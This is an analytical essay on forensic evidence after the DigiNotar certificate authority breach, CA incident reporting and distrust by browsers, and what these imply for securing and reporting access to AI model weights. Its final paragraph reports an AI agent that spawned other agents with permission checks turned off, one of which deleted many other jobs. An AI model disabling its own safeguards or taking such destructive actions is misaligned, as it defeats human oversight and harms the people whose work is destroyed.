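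Public-CA had 198 names and 203 numbers that had not been matched to each other. Most of them probably belong together, but nothing in either list shows which number goes with which name, and even if every name were matched, five numbers would be left over. The other 33 numbers are more worrying because they come from servers whose logs contained no suspicious names. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought it plausible that most or all of the 236 numbers belonged to false certificates, though software errors or abandoned requests could have produced some. DigiNotar revoked them all as a precaution.

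Subtraction works only if at least one copy of a serial number survives. If the intruder had wiped a number from every file, or if new files had overwritten what remained of it, that number would never have entered set A.

### Status checks as evidence

Fox-IT also had serial numbers from a source outside DigiNotar. In 2011, when a browser received a certificate, it usually checked with the CA whether the certificate was still valid. It used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to send the certificate's serial number to a server at the CA, which returned "good", "revoked" or "unknown". DigiNotar's server logged the time, serial number and source internet address of each request.

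Hoogstraaten and colleagues examined about 27 million of these requests. Between 30 July and 29 August, the server had returned "good" for the false Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different addresses. Each address belonged to someone whose browser had received the false certificate when they tried to reach Google. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The rest came mainly from relays that disguise a user's location, so many of those users may have been in Iran too.

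The number of victims is much less certain than the number of addresses, because people in an office can share one address and one person can use several. Some older browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, never made these status checks. An attacker who can send a browser to a fake Google may also be able to block its status requests, which would leave no record of them in the CA's log.

The investigators concluded that the attacker had most likely planted false answers in DNS servers, which sent users to the wrong address until the answers expired. This would explain why the requests came in peaks followed by sudden drops. Some requests also came from people who reached the internet through encrypted connections to other countries, and somebody filtering traffic inside Iran couldn't easily have interfered with those connections.

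The log also helped connect the attack to the break-in. The first three requests about the Google certificate came from an Iranian address that had also connected to DigiNotar's hacked web server. Another Iranian address sent a request about a false Yahoo certificate, presumably as a test, less than two hours after the intruder made the certificate. The same address later contacted the hacked web server directly, and five seconds afterwards the same request came through a relay the intruder often used, so the intruder had probably forgotten to hide their location.

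Browsers also sent 545 requests about eight other serial numbers that DigiNotar couldn't identify. Four of these were in the serial-number databases, and the other four were in none of the databases, even the deleted ones. They could have belonged to false certificates that the subtraction missed, or come from meaningless requests by curious researchers, a possibility that Prins raises in the interim report. The requests were few enough to be consistent with a few targeted attacks, but nobody ever found the certificates.

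### Revoking certificates that nobody can find

DigiNotar's server had returned "good" for the Google certificate even though the CA had no record of issuing it. This was standard behaviour at the time. The server checked whether the certificate's serial number was on a list of revoked certificates, and returned "good" if it wasn't.

On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule on 1 September. From then on, the server looked up each certificate's serial number in DigiNotar's back-office records and answered "revoked" if it wasn't there. This let DigiNotar reject false certificates without having to find them first.

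The records that made this possible were on a part of the network that the intruder had also entered. The intruder evidently had not added orders for the certificates that the July test caught, or the test would have found nothing wrong. A more careful intruder might have added them.

A false certificate could also have copied the serial number of a genuine one. DigiNotar's staff had made such a duplicate themselves to revoke the Google certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the intruder might have been able to copy the dates and other details, leaving only the public key different. The new rule would have accepted such a certificate because its serial number was on the approved list. This possibility also cast doubt on certificates that appeared to date from before the break-in, so DigiNotar eventually had to revoke nearly every certificate it had issued publicly.

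### Why the total stayed unknown

The CA software stored its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled. It signed them in blocks so that staff could detect changes, and two log files from Public-CA failed this check. But signatures can't reveal events that the software never recorded. On 2 July, the logging service on Qualified-CA, which handled government certificates, stopped for eight hours, presumably because the intruder had switched it off.

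Prins had written in the interim report that the logs on that server "validate as correct" and that Fox-IT had found no deleted log files there. Both statements can be true of a log with eight hours missing. He also reported 531 false certificates and "no indication" of more, though he warned elsewhere in the report that others might exist. By the final report, Hoogstraaten and colleagues considered the total impossible to verify. They pointed out that an intruder could have saved a copy of the databases and logs, issued certificates and then restored the copy.

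Searching the logs for suspicious names could miss a false certificate for an ordinary Dutch customer, because it would have looked like normal business. Between 7 and 9 July, outside office hours, the intruder appears to have reissued some old requests on Public-CA. One of them, for a Dutch municipality's secure website, went through twice with different CA keys, and the municipality's name isn't on the list of 531.

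DigiNotar's HSM might have supplied better evidence, but it kept only a short log. Turning off the HSM erased the log, and this had already happened by the time Fox-IT arrived. The manufacturer recommended sending the log to a separate server, but DigiNotar hadn't done so.

The intruder did not cause every gap in the evidence. According to DigiNotar, one of its administrators had probably deleted the web server's early logs to free disk space. Fox-IT recovered 1,583 relevant entries by searching the whole disk for fragments. The Dutch interior ministry, which had taken over the investigation, chose not to have the backup tapes, about 40 workstations or the laptops preserved. The number of laptops was unknown because DigiNotar had no complete list of its equipment. The investigators never studied one workstation that the intruder had probably used to enter the secured segment, so they could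 not establish how the intruder reached that segment.

The firewall's logs were more useful because the firewall stored them on a separate management server. Fox-IT could use their entries for June and July, about 113 million in total, to trace the intruder's movement between parts of the network. But Fox-IT couldn't tell from these logs what the intruder had signed, since the firewall recorded only connections between machines, not what the machines did.

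### The card in the vault

Even with full control of a CA server, the intruder could sign with the CA's key only if an employee had activated it in the HSM with a smartcard and PIN. If a key was inactive when the break-in began and its card stayed out of the HSM throughout, the intruder could not have used that key, whatever the server's logs contained.

A notebook recording when staff inserted and removed each card could therefore have cleared some of DigiNotar's CAs, but the company had no such record. Fox-IT had to look for indirect signs that a key had been active, and it found one in the lists of revoked certificates, which a CA has to sign. The logs showed that 62 CAs on six servers had signed these lists automatically, so their keys must have been active at those times. One of them was DigiNotar's main root. CAs usually keep a root key offline, but DigiNotar kept this one in a networked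 HSM.

Fox-IT cleared only one CA, which issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had reached its server and installed a password-cracking program, but DigiNotar reported that the card for this CA had been in a vault for the whole period. The other evidence was consistent with that report. The server had no unexplained serial numbers and did not sign revocation lists automatically, and its logs showed no activity from 17 June to 22 July.

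The conclusion still depends heavily on what DigiNotar said about the vault, which is grade one of the four grades of evidence described earlier. A register signed by two people each time they opened the vault would have been stronger evidence, and an intruder working over the internet could not have altered it.

Fox-IT could not clear Taxi-CA because there was no record of where its card had been. Taxi-CA didn't sign revocation lists automatically either, and it had no unusual log entries, but it did have 24 unexplained serial numbers. DigiNotar mentioned intensive testing of Taxi-CA, which might explain some of them.

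### The audits that DigiNotar had passed

DigiNotar had a valid audit certificate when the intruder broke in. PricewaterhouseCoopers' *Certificate* (2010), dated 1 November 2010, confirmed that the company met two ETSI standards, one for legally binding signatures and one covering Extended Validation certificates for websites. It was valid for three years, subject to yearly follow-up audits. In September 2011, Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla confirmed that Mozilla had been relying on this audit.

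DigiNotar had passed a WebTrust audit too. PricewaterhouseCoopers' *Independent Auditors' Report*, from December 2008, covers its Extended Validation certificates over the previous year and a half. The auditors' only exception was that the certificates lacked a field for the type of business. They otherwise accepted management's assertion that DigiNotar had effective controls to protect its keys.

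The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, reached the opposite conclusion about one of the ETSI standards less than eleven months after the 2010 certificate. *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) reported that OPTA found DigiNotar had broken the standard for legally binding signatures on quite a few points, as well as Dutch law. OPTA had an advantage over the auditors, since it had obtained the latest audit report and used Fox-IT's findings to decide whether DigiNotar had broken the rules, according to a later decision on the case, ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*.

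In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability* (Schultze, 2011), a discussion on Mozilla's mailing list, participants argued over who was to blame. Jean-Marc Desperrier suggested that either the standards allowed serious weaknesses, DigiNotar had hidden something from its auditors, or the auditors had done a bad job. The one-page audit certificate didn't describe any tests, so outsiders couldn't tell from it which explanation was right. Schultze wondered whether Mozilla should have required CAs to disclose more of the audit documents.

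The audit may also have been accurate when it was done and out of date by June, although that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Putting every CA server under one password and keeping the logs on those same servers are design choices, which companies don't usually make quickly. Prins mentions a possible break-in at DigiNotar's web server in May 2009, which the security company F-Secure reported only after the 2011 scandal. If it happened, it was about eighteen months before the audit certificate.

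CERT.at (2011), Austria's computer emergency team, wrote that a well-known firm's audit had found no problems despite massive, systematic security failures. It blamed the fact that a CA pays for its own audit and needs a good result. That concern is fair, but an auditor chosen by someone else would also have needed to ask the right question. For example, the auditor could have asked for a record of when each activation card was in use, which DigiNotar could not have produced.

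### Could investigators do this again?

Fox-IT could identify the Google attack's victims only because their browsers had contacted DigiNotar to check the certificate's status. Many browsers and CAs have since moved away from these checks, which use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). The CA/Browser Forum had already made such services optional and lists of revoked certificates compulsory (heise online, *Schedule published*). Google Trust Services postponed the end of its service to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, 2025, *OCSP Support Update*).

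Let's Encrypt's main reason for ending OCSP was privacy. A status request shows the CA which website somebody is visiting and from what IP address. Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no record of this, but *Intent to End OCSP Service*, a 2024 announcement from its parent organisation, ISRG, warned that a government could legally compel a CA to collect it. Fox-IT found victims in Iran using this kind of log, which a government could also use to watch its citizens.

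With a revocation list, the browser downloads the serial numbers of many revoked certificates and checks the site's certificate against them itself. The CA doesn't learn which site the person is visiting, so after an attack it can't work out who received a false certificate. A CA also can't repeat DigiNotar's emergency switch, which let its server reject any serial number it didn't recognise, because a CA can list only the numbers it knows. If a CA lost track of its certificates today, browser makers would probably have to block the CA's own certificate, along with all the legitimate ones beneath it.

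Finding the false certificates would be easier now, because Chrome rejects a certificate without proof of logging and anyone can search the Certificate Transparency logs. An investigator could compare those logs with the CA's orders without relying on the CA's damaged databases. But the logs don't record whose browsers received a certificate. Giving up status checks is probably still worth it, since they reported people's browsing every day to help with a rare disaster, though the next group of victims may never find out they were affected.

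### "No evidence of access" to model weights

After an intruder spends a month inside its network, an AI developer might announce that it found "no evidence" that anyone copied its model weights. Fox-IT could accurately have said almost the same about DigiNotar's government certificates, since it had no proof that the intruder had made any. But that statement would not have been a reason to trust the certificates, because eight hours of logs were missing, two serial numbers were unexplained, and a key had been active during the break-in.

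A lack of evidence of theft is reassuring only if a theft would have left a record that the intruder couldn't alter. The developer therefore needs to keep its access logs on machines that its ordinary administrators can't change. Hoogstraaten and colleagues suggest putting the logging server behind a one-way gateway, which lets records in but gives an intruder no route back to edit them. The developer should also check regularly that records are still arriving, because even a secure server will have no entries for the hours when the program that sends them was switched off.

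A safe like the vault could provide another kind of evidence. If the developer keeps an encrypted backup of the weights and locks the only decryption key in a safe, the safe's signed register can show that nobody could have read that backup during the break-in. The register can't show the same for the decrypted copies used to answer customers' questions, because those are always in use, as most of DigiNotar's keys were.

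If an AI company's access records have a gap, evidence from outside the company is unlikely to fill it. A victim's browser exposed the DigiNotar breach because the intruder's fraudulent certificates had to be shown to browsers to work, but a thief can use stolen weights without showing them to anyone.

After a break-in, the developer should therefore say which copies of the weights its records cover, for what dates, and whether the intruder could have changed those records. If the logs have an eight-hour gap, the developer should disclose it and say that it doesn't know whether anyone copied the weights during those hours. That would be unpleasant to publish, but more accurate than "no evidence of access".

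## Reporting incidents and withdrawing trust

DigiNotar found false certificates on 19 July 2011 and kept quiet until a Gmail user exposed the break-in almost six weeks later. A CA that did this today would break a reporting rule after 72 hours. Browsers could also stop trusting it because of its silence, even if nobody had misused a certificate.

### What a CA has to report

The root programs share CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023), which they last revised in March 2026. An incident is any failure by a CA to keep a commitment, whether the commitment comes from its own CPS, the CA/Browser Forum or a root program. The failure doesn't have to harm anyone, so Microsoft's typo counted as an incident.

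The CA files its report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. Anyone can read the report there and ask the CA questions about it. These are the main deadlines:

| When | What the CA must do |
|---|---|
| Within 72 hours of learning of the incident | Post a first report (or answer an outsider's), giving the known impact and whether the problem is contained |
| Within 14 days of that first disclosure | Post a full report |
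| Within 7 days of any question | Reply, if only to say when the answer will come |
| Within 3 days of a change to a promised fix | Post an update |

The full report follows a template. The CA states how many certificates were affected and how many are still valid. If fewer than 10,000 were affected, it must attach a list with each one's serial number and hash so that outsiders can look them up. The timeline must start before anyone noticed the problem, with the software or policy change that introduced it. For each cause, the CA explains when it arose and why nobody caught it. The CA must also list related incidents from at least the past two years, including those at other CAs, which makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the new one.

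The template has a heading, "Where we got lucky?", for things that limited the damage but that the CA can't count on next time, such as an outside researcher happening to find the fault. The CA should normally add a fix for each. Every fix needs a due date and a way to tell whether it worked, preferably one the public can check.

When the CA has made all the fixes and answered all the questions, it asks to close the report. A moderator makes a last call for comments before the report is closed. A CA can file a report privately if publishing it would help attackers, but it has to file a public one once the danger has passed.

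Root programs consider how a CA handles incidents as well as how many it has. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident*, a guide for CAs, says that the speed and quality of a CA's response strongly affect how much Mozilla trusts it.

### A good report and a poor one

Microsoft's July 2025 report on 784 certificates that contradicted its certification practice statement is a good one. Microsoft explained where the faulty templates had come from and why its checking tools had missed the problem, rather than just blaming a missing field. It found the certificates through monitoring it had added after the typo, which is decent evidence that the earlier fix worked.

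Mozilla's list of model reports, from Let's Encrypt, Google Trust Services and the Greek CA HARICA, predates the current template. Mozilla praises the reports for much the same things, such as HARICA asking "why" after each answer until it reached an underlying cause.

eMudhra's response to its guessable keys went badly after a quick start. According to The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026), eMudhra acknowledged the researcher's report at 21:28 UTC on 17 October and had revoked all eight certificates by 09:38 the next morning. Mozilla sent it further questions on 20 October. Two days later, eMudhra announced in a press release that it had acted diligently and disclosed promptly. The questions still had no answer on 23 October, and both Chrome's root program and Mozilla complained in public.

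eMudhra had not yet broken the seven-day rule. But it had found time to praise its own response before it had explained to browser makers how one of its private keys came to be 4. It apologised for the flaw on 26 October and promised an independent review.

According to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, the full report came on 10 November. That was at least a week late, since the full report was due on 3 November even counting from 20 October, the last day allowed for a first report.

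It also described a more serious problem that affected all sixteen keys eMudhra had created at the April 2025 ceremony, not just the eight weak ones. When staff imported them, the private keys passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer, outside the HSM, and anyone who controlled that computer could have copied them. The other eight were RSA keys that nobody could guess, but eMudhra couldn't show that it had handled them as its CPS required. Four of them had been in use in the United States since May.

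eMudhra confirmed this problem only in early November, after root programs had discussed the rule on moving keys. By then its Bugzilla ticket had drawn a crowd. Mozilla's tracker shows at least 45 comments and 96 people following the ticket within about a week. The questioning probably helped to double the known size of the incident.

A CA must give a reason when it revokes a certificate. eMudhra gave "key compromise" for the weak keys and "cessation of operation", which a CA might use when it retires a service, for the RSA keys. A commenter asked why, if eMudhra couldn't account for the RSA keys, it hadn't treated them as compromised too. eMudhra had not replied four days later. It may have had a defence, since the test in the Baseline Requirements is whether an unauthorised person had access to a key, and eMudhra had no evidence that anyone did. But it should have made that argument on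 the ticket.

### Would private review work better?

Some CAs think this much publicity makes reports worse. In *Further Improving the CCADB Incident Reporting Guidelines*, Dickson (2024) asked for comments on the current template. Sandy Balzer of the CA SwissSign warned that asking for "official commitments" could lead to lawyers writing the reports. The more detail a CA gives, the more others can misread or quote out of context. Balzer suggested following aviation, where experts review an incident before the public sees the report.

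Mike Shaver, another participant, had already replied that aviation was a reason for more rigour, because aviation investigators follow up to check whether the fixes worked. Root programs went ahead with the new template. They also allowed staff to post from a shared company account, so that criticism falls on the company rather than the person who wrote the answer.

Balzer's fear about lawyers is reasonable, and a private review might produce more careful first drafts. But the commenter who asked about eMudhra's revocation reasons would not have seen the report until the experts had finished reviewing it.

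### Blocking a key or setting a cut-off date

Each root program decides which CAs its own software trusts. Google's test is whether a CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it, which leaves Google a lot of room for judgement.

In an emergency, a browser maker can block a key within hours. Mozilla received the eMudhra report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the weak keys' certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the hashes of the public keys. This covered every certificate for those keys, including the ones Sectigo had signed. Users didn't have to update or restart either browser.

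A block breaks every site that relies on the key. That makes sense when strangers can work out the key on a laptop, but it's too harsh for a CA that is merely unreliable, so Google gives such a CA a cut-off date for new certificates. Chrome checks the earliest timestamp that a Certificate Transparency log gave the certificate. If the timestamp is on or before the cut-off, the site keeps working until the certificate expires. If it is later, visitors get a full-page warning. Google doesn't rely on the start date in the certificate because the CA writes that date and could make it earlier than the real one.

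The site's visitors notice nothing if its owner switches to another CA at the next renewal. The distrusted CA can no longer sell certificates to sites that want Chrome users as visitors.

| CA | Google's main complaint | Last day for new certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Entrust | Six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve | 11 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | A similar pattern, with "a loss of integrity" over the previous year | 31 July 2025 |
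| eMudhra's remaining root | No convincing proof that the danger ended with the known weak keys | 16 November 2026 |

### What gets a CA removed

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security - Entrust Certificate Distrust* (2024), published on 27 June, criticizes Entrust for making no measurable progress after repeatedly reporting failures and promising improvements. It does not accuse Entrust of losing a key. Hours earlier, Ristić (2024) had written in *Entrust in Trouble* that the company's persistent problems with root programs went back to 2020.

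Google gave almost the same reasons on 30 May 2025 for dropping Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese phone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA.

Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), expressed disappointment at the decision in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* but wrote that the company understood what had led to it. In a statement quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, Wilkinson had also assured customers that the events had "no security implications". CCADB's guidelines now list a nearly identical sentence as an example of bad practice, because nobody can verify it. The reassurance also didn't address Google's complaint, since a CA that takes years to fix small faults may be just as slow when somebody steals a key.

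eMudhra's case was different because the keys really were dangerous. Chrome removed the root above the weak keys. It then turned to eMudhra's other root, whose key nobody had shown to be weak or stolen. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google's team explained that eMudhra had not answered questions about its handling of keys in a way that ruled out a wider risk. Google didn't need to prove that anybody had copied the second root's key. It was up to eMudhra to account for the key, and it failed to.

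By contrast, an AI developer that announces "no evidence of access" after a break-in is asking everyone to keep trusting it until somebody else proves a theft.

### Are the largest CAs too big to remove?

Removing a CA hurts its customers, who did nothing wrong. After the October revocations, American customers with about 30,800 eMudhra certificates moved to the company's second root. Then InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities, declared its CA under that root "no longer viable for public trust" and asked institutions to replace the certificates by the end of 16 November. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* infers that these were the same customers. If so, some universities had to replace their certificates twice in about a month.

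Withdrawing trust is harder when the CA is large, because a browser maker that causes warnings on a third of the web will mostly annoy its own users. Symantec got about two years. Entrust had 138 days between the announcement and the cut-off, while Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock had 63. Those differences may have other causes, but a large CA can reasonably expect more time.

A large CA can't expect to keep browsers' trust regardless of its conduct, since browsers removed Symantec too. Cut-off dates have made removal much less disruptive than it was then, and shorter certificate lifetimes also help. A certificate issued just before Entrust's cut-off could last 398 days. The limit is now 200, so a distrusted CA's last certificates expire sooner.

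Root programs are also trying to make sudden certificate replacements less disruptive. Since September 2025, Mozilla has required CAs to rehearse mass revocations every year and to warn customers against using public certificates on systems that can't handle such a revocation. In 2024, a DigiCert customer obtained a temporary restraining order to delay a revocation. In *Incident Response Done Right*, on the Unmitigated Risk blog, Ryan Hurst blames the trouble on DigiCert's lack of preparation and contrasts it with Let's Encrypt's readiness.

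Google's plan to stop trusting P-256 CA keys in March 2027 is a much larger test because it doesn't exempt old certificates. Google gave site owners 102 days' notice.

### A few companies as judges

The other objection is that the four companies or their foundations that run the main root programs decide which CAs to trust, and a CA can't appeal to an independent body. Google also has a conflict of interest because it runs a CA, Google Trust Services, which could gain customers when Chrome drops a competitor.

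For most CAs, Google's decision to withdraw trust is probably enough to end the business, whatever the other programs do. The usual defence is that several programs decide separately, and they do sometimes differ. Chrome and Mozilla continued to trust the older certificates under eMudhra's second root, while Microsoft scheduled four eMudhra roots to lose default trust in its Edge browser.

The evidence behind Chrome's decision to distrust a CA is on Bugzilla, where the CA can answer and outsiders can see whether the decision fits the record. A company can also overrule Chrome on its own computers by installing the distrusted root there, so Google controls only the default.

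Browser makers also act quickly. Firefox and Chrome had been rejecting the weak keys for four days when Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported on 21 October that India's government had ordered an investigation. But *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* warns that many programs other than browsers never check for revoked certificates and needed their own updates. Apple fixed the command-line tools on its Macs on 9 November, more than three weeks after Firefox and Chrome began rejecting the keys.

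The arrangement works fairly well as a safety mechanism, though it is hard to defend as a court. Google could improve it by going through the incidents one by one when it stops trusting a CA. In its Entrust announcement, Google refers to a pattern in the public reports but leaves readers to reconstruct it.

### What AI developers must report

Two sets of rules now cover the theft of model weights. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. As first adopted, they compare with the CA rules as follows:

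| | CAs | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Any broken rule or commitment | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights |
| First deadline | 72 hours | 15 days after discovery | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |
| Who receives it | The public | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
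| Later reports | Full report within 14 days | Amendments are optional | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 gives the developer a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 has a much narrower trigger for reporting stolen weights than the rule that required Microsoft to report a wrong line in a document. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights in March and the developer finds out a week later. If nobody has been hurt, the clause on weights requires no report. If somebody uses the copy in an attack in September and people die, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, but it may never learn that the attackers used its model.

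The EU code is much better on this point because it treats the theft itself as the incident, but it leaves some doubt about lesser breaches. If an employee gave themselves permission to copy the weights and apparently never used it, the developer would have to decide whether that was "serious". A CA whose CPS forbade such access would have to report it.

The public may never see these reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state is to publish only a yearly anonymized summary that combines the incidents. The EU code doesn't require developers to publish their reports either. Secrecy is justified while an intruder might still be inside the network, but CAs face the same problem, and their rules require them to publish once the danger has passed. Unless AI developers also publish afterward, outsiders can't question them as they questioned eMudhra.

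### Who could sanction a developer?

If a developer reported late or couldn't account for its weights, someone would need the power to act. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, which isn't much for a company that spends billions on computing.

When a browser stops trusting a CA whose key was stolen, the CA loses its business and the stolen key becomes useless in that browser, which a fine could not achieve. Nobody can disable stolen model weights this way, so punishing the developer could at most make another theft less likely.

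Customers could leave a developer whose model weights were stolen, but the theft doesn't make the service any worse for them, because it endangers whoever the thief chooses to attack. Browser makers, by contrast, act quickly partly because forged certificates would deceive their own users. Customers also won't hear about a theft unless the developer tells them, so a large buyer would need a contract that requires prompt notice of any unauthorised access and lets the buyer cancel.

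The cloud companies that sell access to several developers' models look most like root programs. They could refuse to list a model until its developer answered questions about who can copy the weights. But some of them have invested in those developers or sell their own models, which is a worse conflict of interest than Google's.

An insurer has a financial reason to question a developer before anything goes wrong. It could make cover depend on an audit of everyone with permission to copy the weights, and charge more if the results were poor. But it has no financial reason to prevent harm it won't have to pay for. For example, a hospital attacked with a stolen model may be unable to show which model the attackers used, and then neither the developer nor the insurer pays. A rich developer could also go without the insurance.

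Governments have the strongest powers. Under the AI Act as adopted, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. After a theft, withdrawing the model takes it away from lawful users but leaves the thief's copy running. A government whose departments relied on the model would hesitate to order a withdrawal, much as browser makers hesitated to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

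A government could instead borrow the cut-off date by announcing that, after a certain day, its departments would sign no new contracts with a developer that hadn't answered specified questions about access to its weights. Existing contracts would run until they expired, so nobody's work would stop suddenly. The questions and answers should be public, apart from details that would help an attacker. One government's contracts may be too small a share of a developer's income to matter, so several governments would probably have to adopt the same date.

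## What AI developers say about weight access, and how weights differ from keys

A government that wanted to question developers about their weights could start with what they already publish, though none of it is as detailed as a certification practice statement (CPS). Anthropic seems to have published the most.

### Anthropic's two-person rule

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request at the time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and lets staff laptops run only approved software. The company reports more than 100 new controls.

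This claim is much better than "access is strictly limited" because an auditor could prove it false by finding one employee who got access without a second approval, or one permission that never expired. Anthropic evidently had some exceptions, because it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next tasks. It didn't say how many there were, or whether any applied to the weights.

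Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This promise about the result doesn't cover state hackers who target the company specifically, or "sophisticated insiders". *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* started the argument over cloud companies' staff, which centres on these insiders. Under Anthropic's definition, even a junior engineer who is allowed to request access is "sophisticated", so the promise leaves out the people a weight-access claim is about.

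Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its running record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It widened the exclusion in the same month that it introduced the new safeguards. Perhaps Anthropic looked at what its controls could do and narrowed its promise to match, which would be better than leaving a false promise in place.

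Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and commits the company to maintain or improve these protections. Anthropic also recommends much stronger security for developers once AI can automate research. It says they should defend their weights at roughly "SL4" on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by the best state hacking groups, and be able to restrain malicious insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to meeting these recommendations, so they don't describe the security it has in place.

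In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on the weights and marked a redaction next to the two-person rule. It published a similar list in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a reader interested in security, points out that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic has a decent reason for this, since describing an exception to a two-person rule also shows people how to get around it. But a redacted caveat could be as serious as the emergency credentials in the invented statement for Model A, which let a single person copy the weights.

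### Two people out of how many?

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people can request access to the weights or approve a request, though it has published other figures about its staff. In May 2025, 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related roles, and in its current policy Anthropic promises to show each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees.

The missing number matters because a two-person rule gets weaker as more people can take part. Suppose that each person with access has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and that any of them can approve anyone else's request. With *n* people, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

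1 − 0.99^*n* − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n*−1)

That comes to 0.2% for seven people, 6% for 40 and 60% for 200. The two would still have to find each other, and Anthropic could make that harder by requiring the approver to come from another team. The rule is also useful against a lone thief or a single stolen account, however many people have access. But an outsider can't tell whether it offers strong or weak protection against collusion.

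### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI made a similar claim a year earlier, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). More than one person must approve access to the storage that holds research models' weights, and the research network can send data only to approved internet addresses. The claim is about the research environment, so it may not cover the copies of the weights used to serve customers.

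Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each dangerous ability that a model might acquire. These recommendations don't show whether Google has reached those levels.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, made the boldest claim in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). It wrote that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without a state's backing from stealing critical information about its models. Taken literally, this covers a disgruntled engineer with access to the weights, whom Anthropic would exclude. But xAI gave much less detail about how it would stop one.

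None of the four seems to publish a headcount. Using the four grades of evidence, their claims compare as follows:

| Claim | What supports it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic requires a second approval for access to weights | Its own statement, with a redaction | 1 |
| Anthropic's general security meets several outside standards | Audits, of which the public mostly sees the result | 2 |
| OpenAI requires several people to approve access to research weights | Its own statement | 1 |
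| Google DeepMind protects weights at the levels it recommends | A statement of what the levels should be | Not yet a claim |
| xAI can stop attackers without a state's backing | Its own statement | 1 |
| Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in May 2025 | Dated versions of the policy, which anyone can compare | 4 |

The only grade four in the table is for a change of wording, which is not evidence of who has access. Williams and Freund similarly consider Anthropic's newer risk reports and safety roadmap valuable but still largely dependent on self-reporting.

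The audits have some value, since they include a SOC 2 report, the detailed kind that ICANN's auditors also produce. Anthropic says outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early designs for protecting the weights, but it doesn't describe them. Its policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every risk report on time without checking any permissions to copy the weights.

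### The gap Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in access controls that involved the use of its models, not the copying of their weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors, hired through other companies to give feedback on the models, had used them for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Somebody had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

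A few contractors had separately exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send questions to a model. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off their access within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody had taken any weights. That is easy to believe, because an API key lets its holder get answers from a model but doesn't give access to the file that contains its weights.

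Still, these failures affect how much to trust Anthropic's other controls. One setting disabled both a safeguard and its log, and Anthropic had missed this when it wrote its February report. The company concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which plausibly applies to the controls on the weights too.

Another incident in the August report is more relevant to who has access. According to the blog post, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

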